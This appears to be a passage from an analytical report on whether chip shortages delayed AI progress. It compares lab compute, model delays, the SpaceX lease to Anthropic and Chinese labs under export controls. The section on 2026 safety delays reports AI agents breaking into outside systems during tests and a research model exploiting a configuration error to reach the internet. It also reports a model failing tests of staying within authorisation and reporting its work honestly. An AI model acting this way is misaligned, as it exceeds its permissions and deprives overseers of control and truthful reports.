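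None of these reports includes an example of a delayed training run. A site due in 2027 can't have delayed a model that OpenAI trained in 2026, and a lab with several sites can move a run to another one. Delays may matter more as clusters grow. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and deploying it. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster expected around 2030 on current trends would arrive around 2035. Musk wrote in November 2026 that getting so much compute "turned on, cooled and working reliably is incredibly hard", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Data Centre Delays Could Leave AI Firms Short* (2026).

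### Delays for safety in 2026

Some of the best-documented delays of 2026 came from security incidents, not a shortage of chips. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

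OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had tightened security and cut the models off from the internet. The length of the pause is uncertain because NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* (2026) dates the incident to 2 September, while the Press Trust of India gave 20 September. The earlier date may be a misprint. If the later date is correct, the pause lasted no more than eleven days.

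OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled the release after the model did badly in alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped the earlier version (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*).

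The cause of the delay is harder to establish for Anthropic's Mythos. The company announced the model in April 2026 but gave access only to selected cybersecurity professionals, because of its hacking skills. A public version, Fable 5, followed on 9 June, and Anthropic credited new guardrails, Fortune (2026) reported. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) described sceptics who suspected that Anthropic couldn't have handled the extra demand. Anthropic said its only reason was safety. The dates fit both explanations, since its service was failing under heavy load in the spring and it arranged to rent Colossus 1 a month before Fable 5 came out. Either way, the model already existed, and customers waited about two months for a public version.

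### How many delays were due to compute

The table leaves out DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose delays are tied up with American export controls.

| Case | Planned | Actual | Stated cause | Other evidence and rival causes | Did a lack of compute delay research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | May 2024 | August 2024 | Too few chips | Long waits for H100s; xAI still raising money; testing | Probably, by up to three months |
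| Grok 3, start of training | No public date | July 2024 | Needed 100,000 H100s | Far too large a run for xAI's existing chips | Probably, by about two months |
| Grok 3, release | December 2024 | February 2025 | None found | Colossus already running; small team | Little sign of it |
| Orion, later GPT-4.5 | Mid-2024, as Microsoft expected | February 2025 | Work on o1 | Too little data; slow first run; no single large cluster | In part, by an unknown amount |
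| GPT-4.5 for Plus users | 27 February 2025 | About a week later | Out of chips | Slow ChatGPT; very costly model | No |
| GPT-5 | No firm date | August 2025 | None found | Epoch AI suspects limits on time, data and experiments | Perhaps made it smaller |
| Behemoth | April, then June 2025 | No known release | None given publicly | Reported trouble improving the model | No sign of it |
| Grok 5 | End of 2025 | Still awaited in August 2026 | None found | Late cluster; seven models in training; Colossus 1 rented out | Perhaps, by weeks or months |
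| Oracle sites for OpenAI | 2027 | Reportedly 2028 | Oracle denies a delay | Shortages of labour and materials | No affected run known |
| Mythos for the public | April 2026 at the earliest | June 2026 | Safety | Anthropic short of serving capacity | No |
| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | – | Resumed 1 October | Security | None | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | Replaced in November | Alignment tests | None | No |

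Two research delays can be attributed mainly to a lack of compute, those to Grok 2 and the start of Grok 3. Each lasted two to three months, but they overlapped, so xAI lost less time than the two combined. Both happened in 2024, when xAI was a young company trying to catch up, so they may not have delayed the best available models at all. Orion is a possible third case and by far the most important, because it was OpenAI's main attempt to go beyond GPT-4. If a lack of chips caused even a quarter of Orion's eight-month delay, it held back the frontier by two months.

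Many delays never become public, because labs have little reason to announce that a run started late when nobody outside knew it was planned. Andrew Dai's account of research that Google paused for about three months in 2024 appeared only in 2026, after he had left the company.

If a lab never plans a training run because it knows it won't have the chips, the run leaves no record. If xAI had kept to its plan to finish a supercomputer by the autumn of 2025, Grok 3 would have arrived about a year later than it did. Its training would have appeared to be on schedule, even though a lack of chips had set that schedule.

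## Progress at labs, and in years, with more or less computing power

If a shortage of computing power slows AI progress, labs with more of it should tend to build better models, and progress should slow when chips are scarce. Public data allow a rough check of both predictions.

### Five labs compared

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI probably had more computing power than any other AI developers at the end of 2025. The table gives estimates of each lab's computing power in H100-equivalents, beside some evidence about its models. OpenAI's figures come from its own disclosures, while the others come from press reports, an internal OpenAI memo about Anthropic, and guesses about how Google and Meta divide their chips. Anthropic's figure for 2024 is inferred from its cloud bill, which was just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's.

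The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A model's time horizon, as measured by the research organisation METR, is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizons below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the ECI scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its other pages on the index.

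| Lab | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Evidence about its models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.7 million | ECI 126 (GPT-4, March 2023), 142 (o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025); time horizon 214 minutes (GPT-5) |
| Anthropic | – | perhaps 170,000 | about 1.2 million | Time horizon 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025), 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) |
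| Google DeepMind | – | – | 1.0–2.5 million | Behind OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding in May 2026, in Epoch AI's view |
| Meta's AI lab | – | – | perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Behemoth (2025) not clearly better than rivals' best |
| xAI | – | over 100,000 (September) | 600,000–700,000 | Grok 3 and Grok 4 (2025) probably inefficient for their size, in Epoch AI's view |

Epoch AI doesn't know enough about DeepMind or Meta's lab to say how fast their compute has grown. The last column combines two scales with Epoch's judgements, so it gives only a rough ranking of the labs.

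OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had the most compute at the end of 2025 and the strongest models in the spring of 2026, which fits the idea that compute matters. But even if compute had no effect, the same three of the five labs would lead on both by chance one time in ten. The match also depends heavily on how many of Meta's chips its AI lab uses. If the lab uses half of them, it has practically as much compute as Anthropic, and if it uses three-quarters, it has as much as OpenAI.

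### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI fits the prediction best. Its compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and its models repeatedly set the top ECI score, most recently in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra reached 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). However, OpenAI took the lead before most of this growth. It released GPT-4 in March 2023 and had only about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year. Customers and investors attracted by its models then paid for much of the growth.

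Anthropic kept up with OpenAI on much less computing power. According to an OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, around 70 per cent of OpenAI's. Its spending for the year was an even smaller share of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests this is because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year and its Amazon chips were relatively cheap.

The gap in research spending was probably just as large. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 52 per cent of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2025 went to training, research and internal use. If that share held all year, Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion on R&D compute, compared with about $9 billion at OpenAI. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, Anthropic's research should have been about 60 per cent as fast as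 OpenAI's.

It's hard to find a gap that big in the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon 50 per cent longer than GPT-5's, but it came out three and a half months later. METR found that horizons had been doubling roughly every three months, so the later date alone could account for the difference. By this measure, Anthropic and OpenAI were about level at the end of 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent, but that wouldn't change the comparison much.

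Anthropic led on some measures in 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 topped the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in late September with 58 points, while GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier that month. By then Anthropic's disadvantage in compute was shrinking. Epoch AI cites forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year.

Anthropic may have chosen its experiments better, or learned enough from competitors to make up for its smaller budget. Compute may also matter less than the square root implies. With the exponent of 0.22 from the Slack poll of safety researchers, Anthropic would have worked at 80 per cent of OpenAI's speed, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in benchmark scores.

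### Meta and xAI

Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, yet its Llama 4 models had disappointed that spring. That total overstates the computing power available for Llama 4. Many of the chips choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. Moving them to Llama would have been expensive, because Meta credited AI recommendations with much of a 30 per cent rise in the time people spent on Instagram videos. The count also dates from months after Llama 4's release, and Meta gave its AI lab more compute and signed large cloud contracts only in late 2025.

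Still, Meta trained its largest model, Behemoth, with considerably more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and its engineers couldn't improve the model enough to release it. Mark Zuckerberg's expensive recruiting drive later that year suggests he thought the old team had been short of talent as well as chips.

xAI is the clearer exception. It had 100,000 H100s running by September 2024, when Elon Musk already planned to double the cluster within months, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*. Its Grok 4 of July 2025 is still the largest training run on public record. A month later OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained with less compute, and GPT-5 set the top ECI score. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size.

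Part of the reason is that xAI got little work out of each chip. It used about 11 per cent of its chips' top speed for useful model calculations, a measure called "model FLOPs utilization", according to an internal memo reported in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. A researcher at a rival told the publication that most competitors struggled to pass 40 per cent. At 11 per cent, xAI's roughly 500,000 chips do the same work as about 137,500 chips at 40 per cent.

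The figure can be low even when all the chips are switched on, because they may be waiting for data from memory or other chips, or researchers may be studying the results of one experiment before starting the next. Most rivals also found 40 per cent hard to reach, so their real advantage was probably smaller. But the memo suggests that better engineering would have helped xAI more than another 100,000 chips.

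### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

In May 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, rented a large share of its computing power to Anthropic, a competitor whose models were ahead of xAI's. The deal covered all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 accounted for about 300,000 of the roughly 550,000 H100-equivalents at Musk's two Colossus sites.

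SpaceX disclosed the terms in its stock market listing prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, and either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. A revised prospectus, quoted by robonomics in *SpaceX*, put the total at about 325,000 chips, including some at Colossus 2. The full price is therefore about $5.30 per chip per hour for a mix of old H100s and newer Blackwell chips.

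A lab that was short of chips for its own research would be unlikely to give up this many. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote at the time that a lab hoping to remain among the leaders wouldn't part with chips it could use to train or run its models, according to Ji in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Musk's explanation was that the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

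Accounts differ on why the chips were available. SpaceX told investors that the deal would "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. This fits a New York Times report, relayed by IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, that xAI used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025. But the Bloomberg report on the site's mismatched chips and connection delays suggested that the company had no real surplus.

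According to Constantin, the site's network was also ageing, and the other two sites were more than ten miles away. Chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, so fast chips sit idle until results arrive from slower chips and distant buildings. These delays matter less when serving users, because a provider can send each request to a separate group of chips. The newer sites use only Blackwell chips.

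The two accounts are compatible, since chips that a company can't use well are likely to sit idle. Either way, xAI had more chips than it could use productively. SpaceX was about to sell shares, so it had a reason to present the lease as profitable use of spare capacity, but Bloomberg didn't have that incentive.

When its customers were running into usage limits, Anthropic rented expensive chips from a hostile competitor instead of moving enough of its own chips over from research. It said that the leased chips would serve its subscribers, and on the day it announced the lease, it doubled the five-hour limits in Claude Code and removed the tighter limits at peak hours. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute for serving paying customers and at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use.

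This suggests that Anthropic thought its least valuable research was worth more than about $5 per chip per hour. The inference is uncertain because moving chips from research to serving takes time and effort, and because the research bill includes chips that run Claude for Anthropic's own staff. The $5 figure also reflects what research was worth to Anthropic as a business, which may differ from how much it sped up AI progress.

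Anthropic and SpaceX then enlarged their deal. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the chips, expected in December 2026. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Musk had described the original arrangement with Anthropic as a 180-day lease and written, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic’s." He probably wanted to be able to take the chips back. By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had moved the first date on which either could give notice from about August 2026 to January 2027.

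SpaceX was still competing and adding computing power. It had 1.7 gigawatts of capacity at the end of September and expected 2.5 to 3 by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. But Musk's priorities had changed. In August he temporarily renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", the New York Times reported. Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that he also warned that renting out chips might earn more than developing new AI. In November the president of SpaceX's AI division told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic.

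xAI's lease of compute to Anthropic is strong evidence that compute was not what held xAI back in 2026. It doesn't show that compute was unimportant at the frontier, since Anthropic, which was ahead of xAI, was willing to pay billions for it. The lease also means that one lab can be short of compute while another has idle chips, and that trade can relieve some of the shortage.

### Progress in the shortage years

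The two well-documented shortages were in 2023 and 2026. GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to an Epoch AI data insight from 2026. For much of that year, buyers waited up to eleven months for H100s. Rivals needed large clusters to overtake OpenAI and couldn't get them quickly, so the shortage may well have lengthened GPT-4's lead.

The lead could also have lasted for other reasons. OpenAI had started earlier than its competitors, who needed time to learn how to train a model of GPT-4's size. Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, was late for several reasons besides chips. GPT-4 was also a large improvement over earlier models, so its rivals had a lot of catching up to do.

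The pace of the index before and after the shortage at first looks like better evidence. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the top score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. Progress was faster when chips were plentiful than when they were scarce.

The timing doesn't fit well, though. The wait for an H100 fell to three or four months only in February 2024. A lab that ordered chips then would have received them in early summer and needed several more months to install them, train a model and test it. Any benefit should have appeared around the end of 2024, well after April. Reasoning models arrived from September 2024, and the techniques behind them explain the faster progress that followed at least as well. The April date is an estimate from a small number of leading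 models, so the true change could have come later.

In 2026 chips were scarce again, but the index kept rising. It went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend at 14 to 15 points a year, but the difference means little, because an error of one point in each score could put the pace anywhere between 14 and about 17.5. METR's time horizons don't help for this period, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level by the spring.

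Only a severe shortage would show up in these figures. Suppose a lab works at 77 per cent of the speed it had hoped for, like the one in the first section. If the index moves in step with research speed, six months at that pace would reduce the index's gain by about 1.7 points, which is too little to detect with one year's data.

The delay between buying chips and releasing models makes the 2026 figure even less informative. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Cloud providers also need time to install new chips (CoreWeave took about three months in early 2025), and training and testing a large model takes months more. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six months after on-demand chips sold out in February, so it probably trained much of the model on chips ordered in 2024 or 2025, when rental prices were falling. If the shortage of 2026 slowed research, most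 of the effect would appear in models released in 2027.

Labs also had more compute in 2026 than in any earlier year. Anthropic spent about five times as much on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025, and these uses rose from about 52 to at least 66 per cent of its total compute bill. Some of the increase paid for higher prices and for running Claude internally, but research compute didn't shrink. Epoch AI expected the compute of the two leading labs to grow about fourfold in 2026, much as OpenAI's had in 2024 and 2025. Compute grew at about the same rate in good and bad years for chip buyers, so comparing the years can't show how slower growth would have affected progress.

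### What makes the effect hard to measure

The comparison covers only five labs and a handful of years, so one unusual case changes the result. xAI's difficulties at Colossus or Meta's trouble with Behemoth may reflect a few managers' decisions, and there aren't enough other labs to average out the effect of those decisions.

Successful labs also find it easier to raise money for chips. Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026 as customers took up its coding tools, and investors followed. By October it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It had also promised to spend hundreds of billions on future computing power. If Anthropic has both excellent models and huge data centres in 2028, anyone who simply compares labs will attribute to the data centres some of the success that paid for them.

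Ideas spread between labs, which helps those with less computing power catch up. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A lab can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, often called distillation, and Epoch estimates with low confidence that this could reduce the compute needed several-fold.

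Epoch doubts that such shortcuts can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, which is roughly what many Chinese labs face. But OpenAI had only about two and a half times as much compute as xAI at the end of 2025, and the gaps between the other labs were smaller. Copying could completely hide the effect of differences that small. Because of copying, comparing labs can also understate what compute does for the whole field. If OpenAI uses its chips to discover a better method and four competitors copy it, all five improve, and comparing them shows no benefit from OpenAI's larger supply.

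Random errors in the chip counts also make compute look less important than it is. In 2025 SemiAnalysis projected that Colossus 2 would take xAI past Meta and Anthropic by the third quarter (The Decoder, *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*), but Epoch's later estimates put xAI well behind Anthropic at the end of the year. If such errors vary as much as the true differences between labs, a simple regression will find only half the real effect.

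Meta and xAI offer a slightly fairer test because Meta paid for its chips mainly with advertising revenue, and xAI mainly with money from Musk and his investors, rather than by selling successful AI models. Both bought enormous numbers of chips, yet both trailed labs that had grown by selling their models. This suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic had more compute partly because their good models brought in the money for it. Two labs are too few to show how large this effect was, and each had problems of its own. A change in chip supply unrelated to a lab's performance, such as the American export controls on China, would be a better test.

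## Chinese labs under US chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China for national security reasons. The controls limited Chinese labs but not American ones, and had nothing to do with how good a lab's models were or how much money it could raise. This makes them the nearest thing to a natural experiment on compute. If compute sets the pace of progress, Chinese labs should trail American ones by a margin that fits their smaller supply.

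The export controls are an imperfect test of whether a shortage of computing power holds back AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the first rule, so there is little record of how Chinese and American chatbots compared before the controls. Chinese labs would probably have had fewer chips than American labs anyway, because they have far less capital, as Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee. They also obtained a great deal of computing power despite the rules.

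### What reached China under each rule

The first rule limited a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China. Both had slower connections, but the H800 kept the H100's full arithmetic speed. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department closed this loophole. It also limited "performance density" to stop buyers getting round the rule by combining many small chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed, but its fast memory suits it to running trained models for users.

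The chip counts in the table are estimates from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by a newsletter on Chinese technology.

| From | American rule | What reached China legally |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | No general limit on AI chips | About 198,000 A100s, worth 62,000 H100s |
| October 2022 | Limits on arithmetic and connection speed | About 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, worth 155,000 H100s |
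| October 2023 | Tighter limits, including one on performance density | About 1.5 million H20s, worth 224,000 H100s |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | H20 sales stopped |
| July 2025 | H20 restriction lifted | Few, because China then restricted imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Uncertain, because China discouraged imports |
| November 2026 | Licence needed to give Chinese firms remote use of large overseas clusters | Some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get one |

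Since mid-2025, the Chinese government has caused part of the shortage. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, with a 25 per cent charge on each chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that China in effect blocked the chips to push its companies towards domestic ones. In November 2026 Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the H200, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

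Chinese firms get most of their computing power from sources other than legal chip imports. ChinaTalk estimates that they have about 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally, 450,000 smuggled, 900,000 made in China and a little over a million used remotely in overseas data centres. The total is 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. An estimate in a second ChinaTalk article, based on how much compute China's models need, is also 2.8 million, but it involves more guesswork. OpenAI alone had 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

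The estimates for smuggled and rented chips are the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the total in two ways, from chips that went missing outside China and from the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sold. The first method assumes that about a quarter of the smuggling has been discovered, which nobody can check.

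Chinese labs could legally rent advanced chips abroad until November 2026. The Commerce Department had advised that export controls did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Labs have used data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia to train their models, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. ChinaTalk doubts that labs could use distant chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communication. That doubt seems misplaced, since the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with one another and not with researchers in Beijing.

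### What the labs say about the limit

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025). DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) was more specific. It said that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs", and that the company planned to use more compute for pre-training. This is good evidence because the engineers were explaining a particular weakness to other specialists, and a lack of compute is a plausible cause of it. The same model roughly matched GPT-5 on reasoning tests.

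The next model was larger, but only modestly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate its compute. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, so

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

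By a rule of thumb, DeepSeek-V4 took about 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly half of what GPT-4 took three years earlier. The rule leaves out some of the work, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model of January 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek's training compute therefore grew about 2.4-fold in fifteen months, or twofold a year, while the industry's largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year.

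The bluntest statement about the compute shortage comes from minutes of a meeting Liang held with investors in the summer of 2026. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang) reports that he blamed a lack of compute for every difference from American labs, including those in talent and applications. He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leaders and said it had got comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. Neither Liang nor the company has confirmed the minutes, but *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that days after the comments went viral, DeepSeek told investors it was suspending its second fundraising round.

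Liang was raising money for chips at the time, so he had a reason to overstate how much the chip shortage mattered. He also said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters, which he gave as the size of the largest models, even if it spent all $7.4 billion of its new funding on compute. So by 2026 DeepSeek was short of money as well as chips, which was not how Liang had described it in 2024.

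A circulated transcript of the meeting, also unconfirmed, includes answers that point the other way. In The Low Down's translation, Liang says that exploratory research needs very few chips and mainly needs ideas. He says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and that time limited how fast they could expand this work. He expected Chinese labs to solve the problem within a year. If the transcript is accurate, at least some of DeepSeek's lag in 2026 came from starting late on expensive training data.

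Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has said that the company's shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years. Tang Jie of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said in early 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. But in June, when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese lab would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long.

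### The delay of DeepSeek's R2

After R1's success, outsiders expected DeepSeek to release a successor, R2, within months. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* cites a report by The Information from the summer of 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed its latest model because it feared it couldn't serve users properly. The fear was reasonable, because Moonshot, a Beijing lab, had just released Kimi K2 and had to apologise for how slow it was. The H20, the chip best suited to serving, had also been off the market since April.

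On this account, R2 was a delayed launch, like the staggered release of GPT-4.5, and the delay isn't evidence of a shortage of compute for training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025 and DeepSeek's next large model, V4, appeared only in April 2026, as a preview. Chinese limits on H20 imports may have prolonged the shortage of chips for serving users. DeepSeek may also have struggled to make a model good enough to release, possibly in part because it had too little compute for experiments.

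V4 ran into a shortage of serving capacity too. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek said the model would have limited throughput until Huawei shipped its new Ascend 950 systems in volume in the second half of 2026. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for the smaller Flash version and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". A month later it made a 75 per cent price cut on the Pro version permanent, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. The Huawei systems were not yet due, so the capacity problem may have been milder than DeepSeek suggested.

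### How far behind the Chinese models are

Most estimates of the lag compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but this isn't exactly a comparison between the US and China, since Alibaba keeps its best models closed and some American models are open.

Epoch AI's figures come from its capabilities index. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to find when a closed model first reached each open model's score. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills, and Semafor reported the result in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built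 furniture.

| Measure | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | To October 2025 | 3 months (7 points) | Epoch AI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning tests | 2026 | 3 to 6 months | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Artificial Analysis index, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Furniture assembly | 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
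| Hacking skills, by AISI | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| DeepSeek overall, by Liang's reported estimate | July 2026 | 12 to 18 months | Zhang |
| Chinese model-makers generally | December 2026 | About 6 months | Hindustan Times |

The shortest estimates probably understate how far Chinese labs are behind. The index usually rises about 15 points a year, so a gap of 8 points equals about six months, not four. The two numbers differ because the leading models improve in jumps. GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a GPT model released 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 60 in the meantime. Measuring the lag by the age of the matched model leaves out the progress that the leading models have made since.

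The lag used to be longer. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, and the one that did was Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model but didn't fully match it on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

### The lag that a compute gap should produce

How long a lag should the chip shortage cause? Suppose the leading labs' training compute grows fivefold a year and their methods become three times as efficient each year. Their effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 15-fold a year. A follower that uses the same methods with ten times less compute has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. The leader was at that level some time ago, and the time *L* in years satisfies

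15^*L* = 10, so *L* = ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months.

In general, a compute gap of *G* causes a lag of *L* = ln *G* / ln 15 years. Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the gap, even a huge gap causes only a moderate delay. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold gap doubles the lag to 20 months.

The evidence suggests that US labs use at least about ten times as much compute as Chinese labs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch also tentatively estimates that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much compute to train as DeepSeek's R1. Chip analyst Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, assuming the same amount of training data as another large Chinese model. That is a twentieth of what xAI used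 for Grok 4 a year earlier.

| Compute gap | Based on | Lag the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | o1 and R1 | 10 months |
| 20 times | Liang's figure; Grok 4 and Kimi K3 | 13 months |
| 50 times | Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V4 | 17 months |

Liang's two figures are consistent, since a twentieth of the compute should produce a lag of 13 months and he claimed 12 to 18. This is weak confirmation, because both figures come from the same unconfirmed minutes. The gap in DeepSeek's total chips was also much wider than twentyfold. The company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips in July 2026, and most of them had arrived in the previous two months. The comparisons with Grok 4 are also weak, because xAI probably used its compute inefficiently. Nobody has published how much compute the best closed models of 2026 used.

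Most measured lags are between four and seven months, well below the predictions. By the same formula, a four-month lag corresponds to a gap in effective compute of 15^(4/12) ≈ 2.5 times, and a seven-month lag to about 4.9 times. If the true gap in raw compute is tenfold, Chinese labs get two to four times as much out of each operation as the formula assumes. If it is twentyfold, they get four to eight times as much.

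Compute seems to matter, since the labs with less of it are behind on every measure in the table, but something makes up for much of the shortage. A lab that had to find all its methods alone would do much worse. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, such a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research at about a third of the leader's pace. Its methods would improve 1.4-fold a year instead of threefold, and its lag would grow by more than three months every year. The increase in lag that Epoch found, from three to four months, is too small to tell whether this has begun.

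### How labs with little compute keep up

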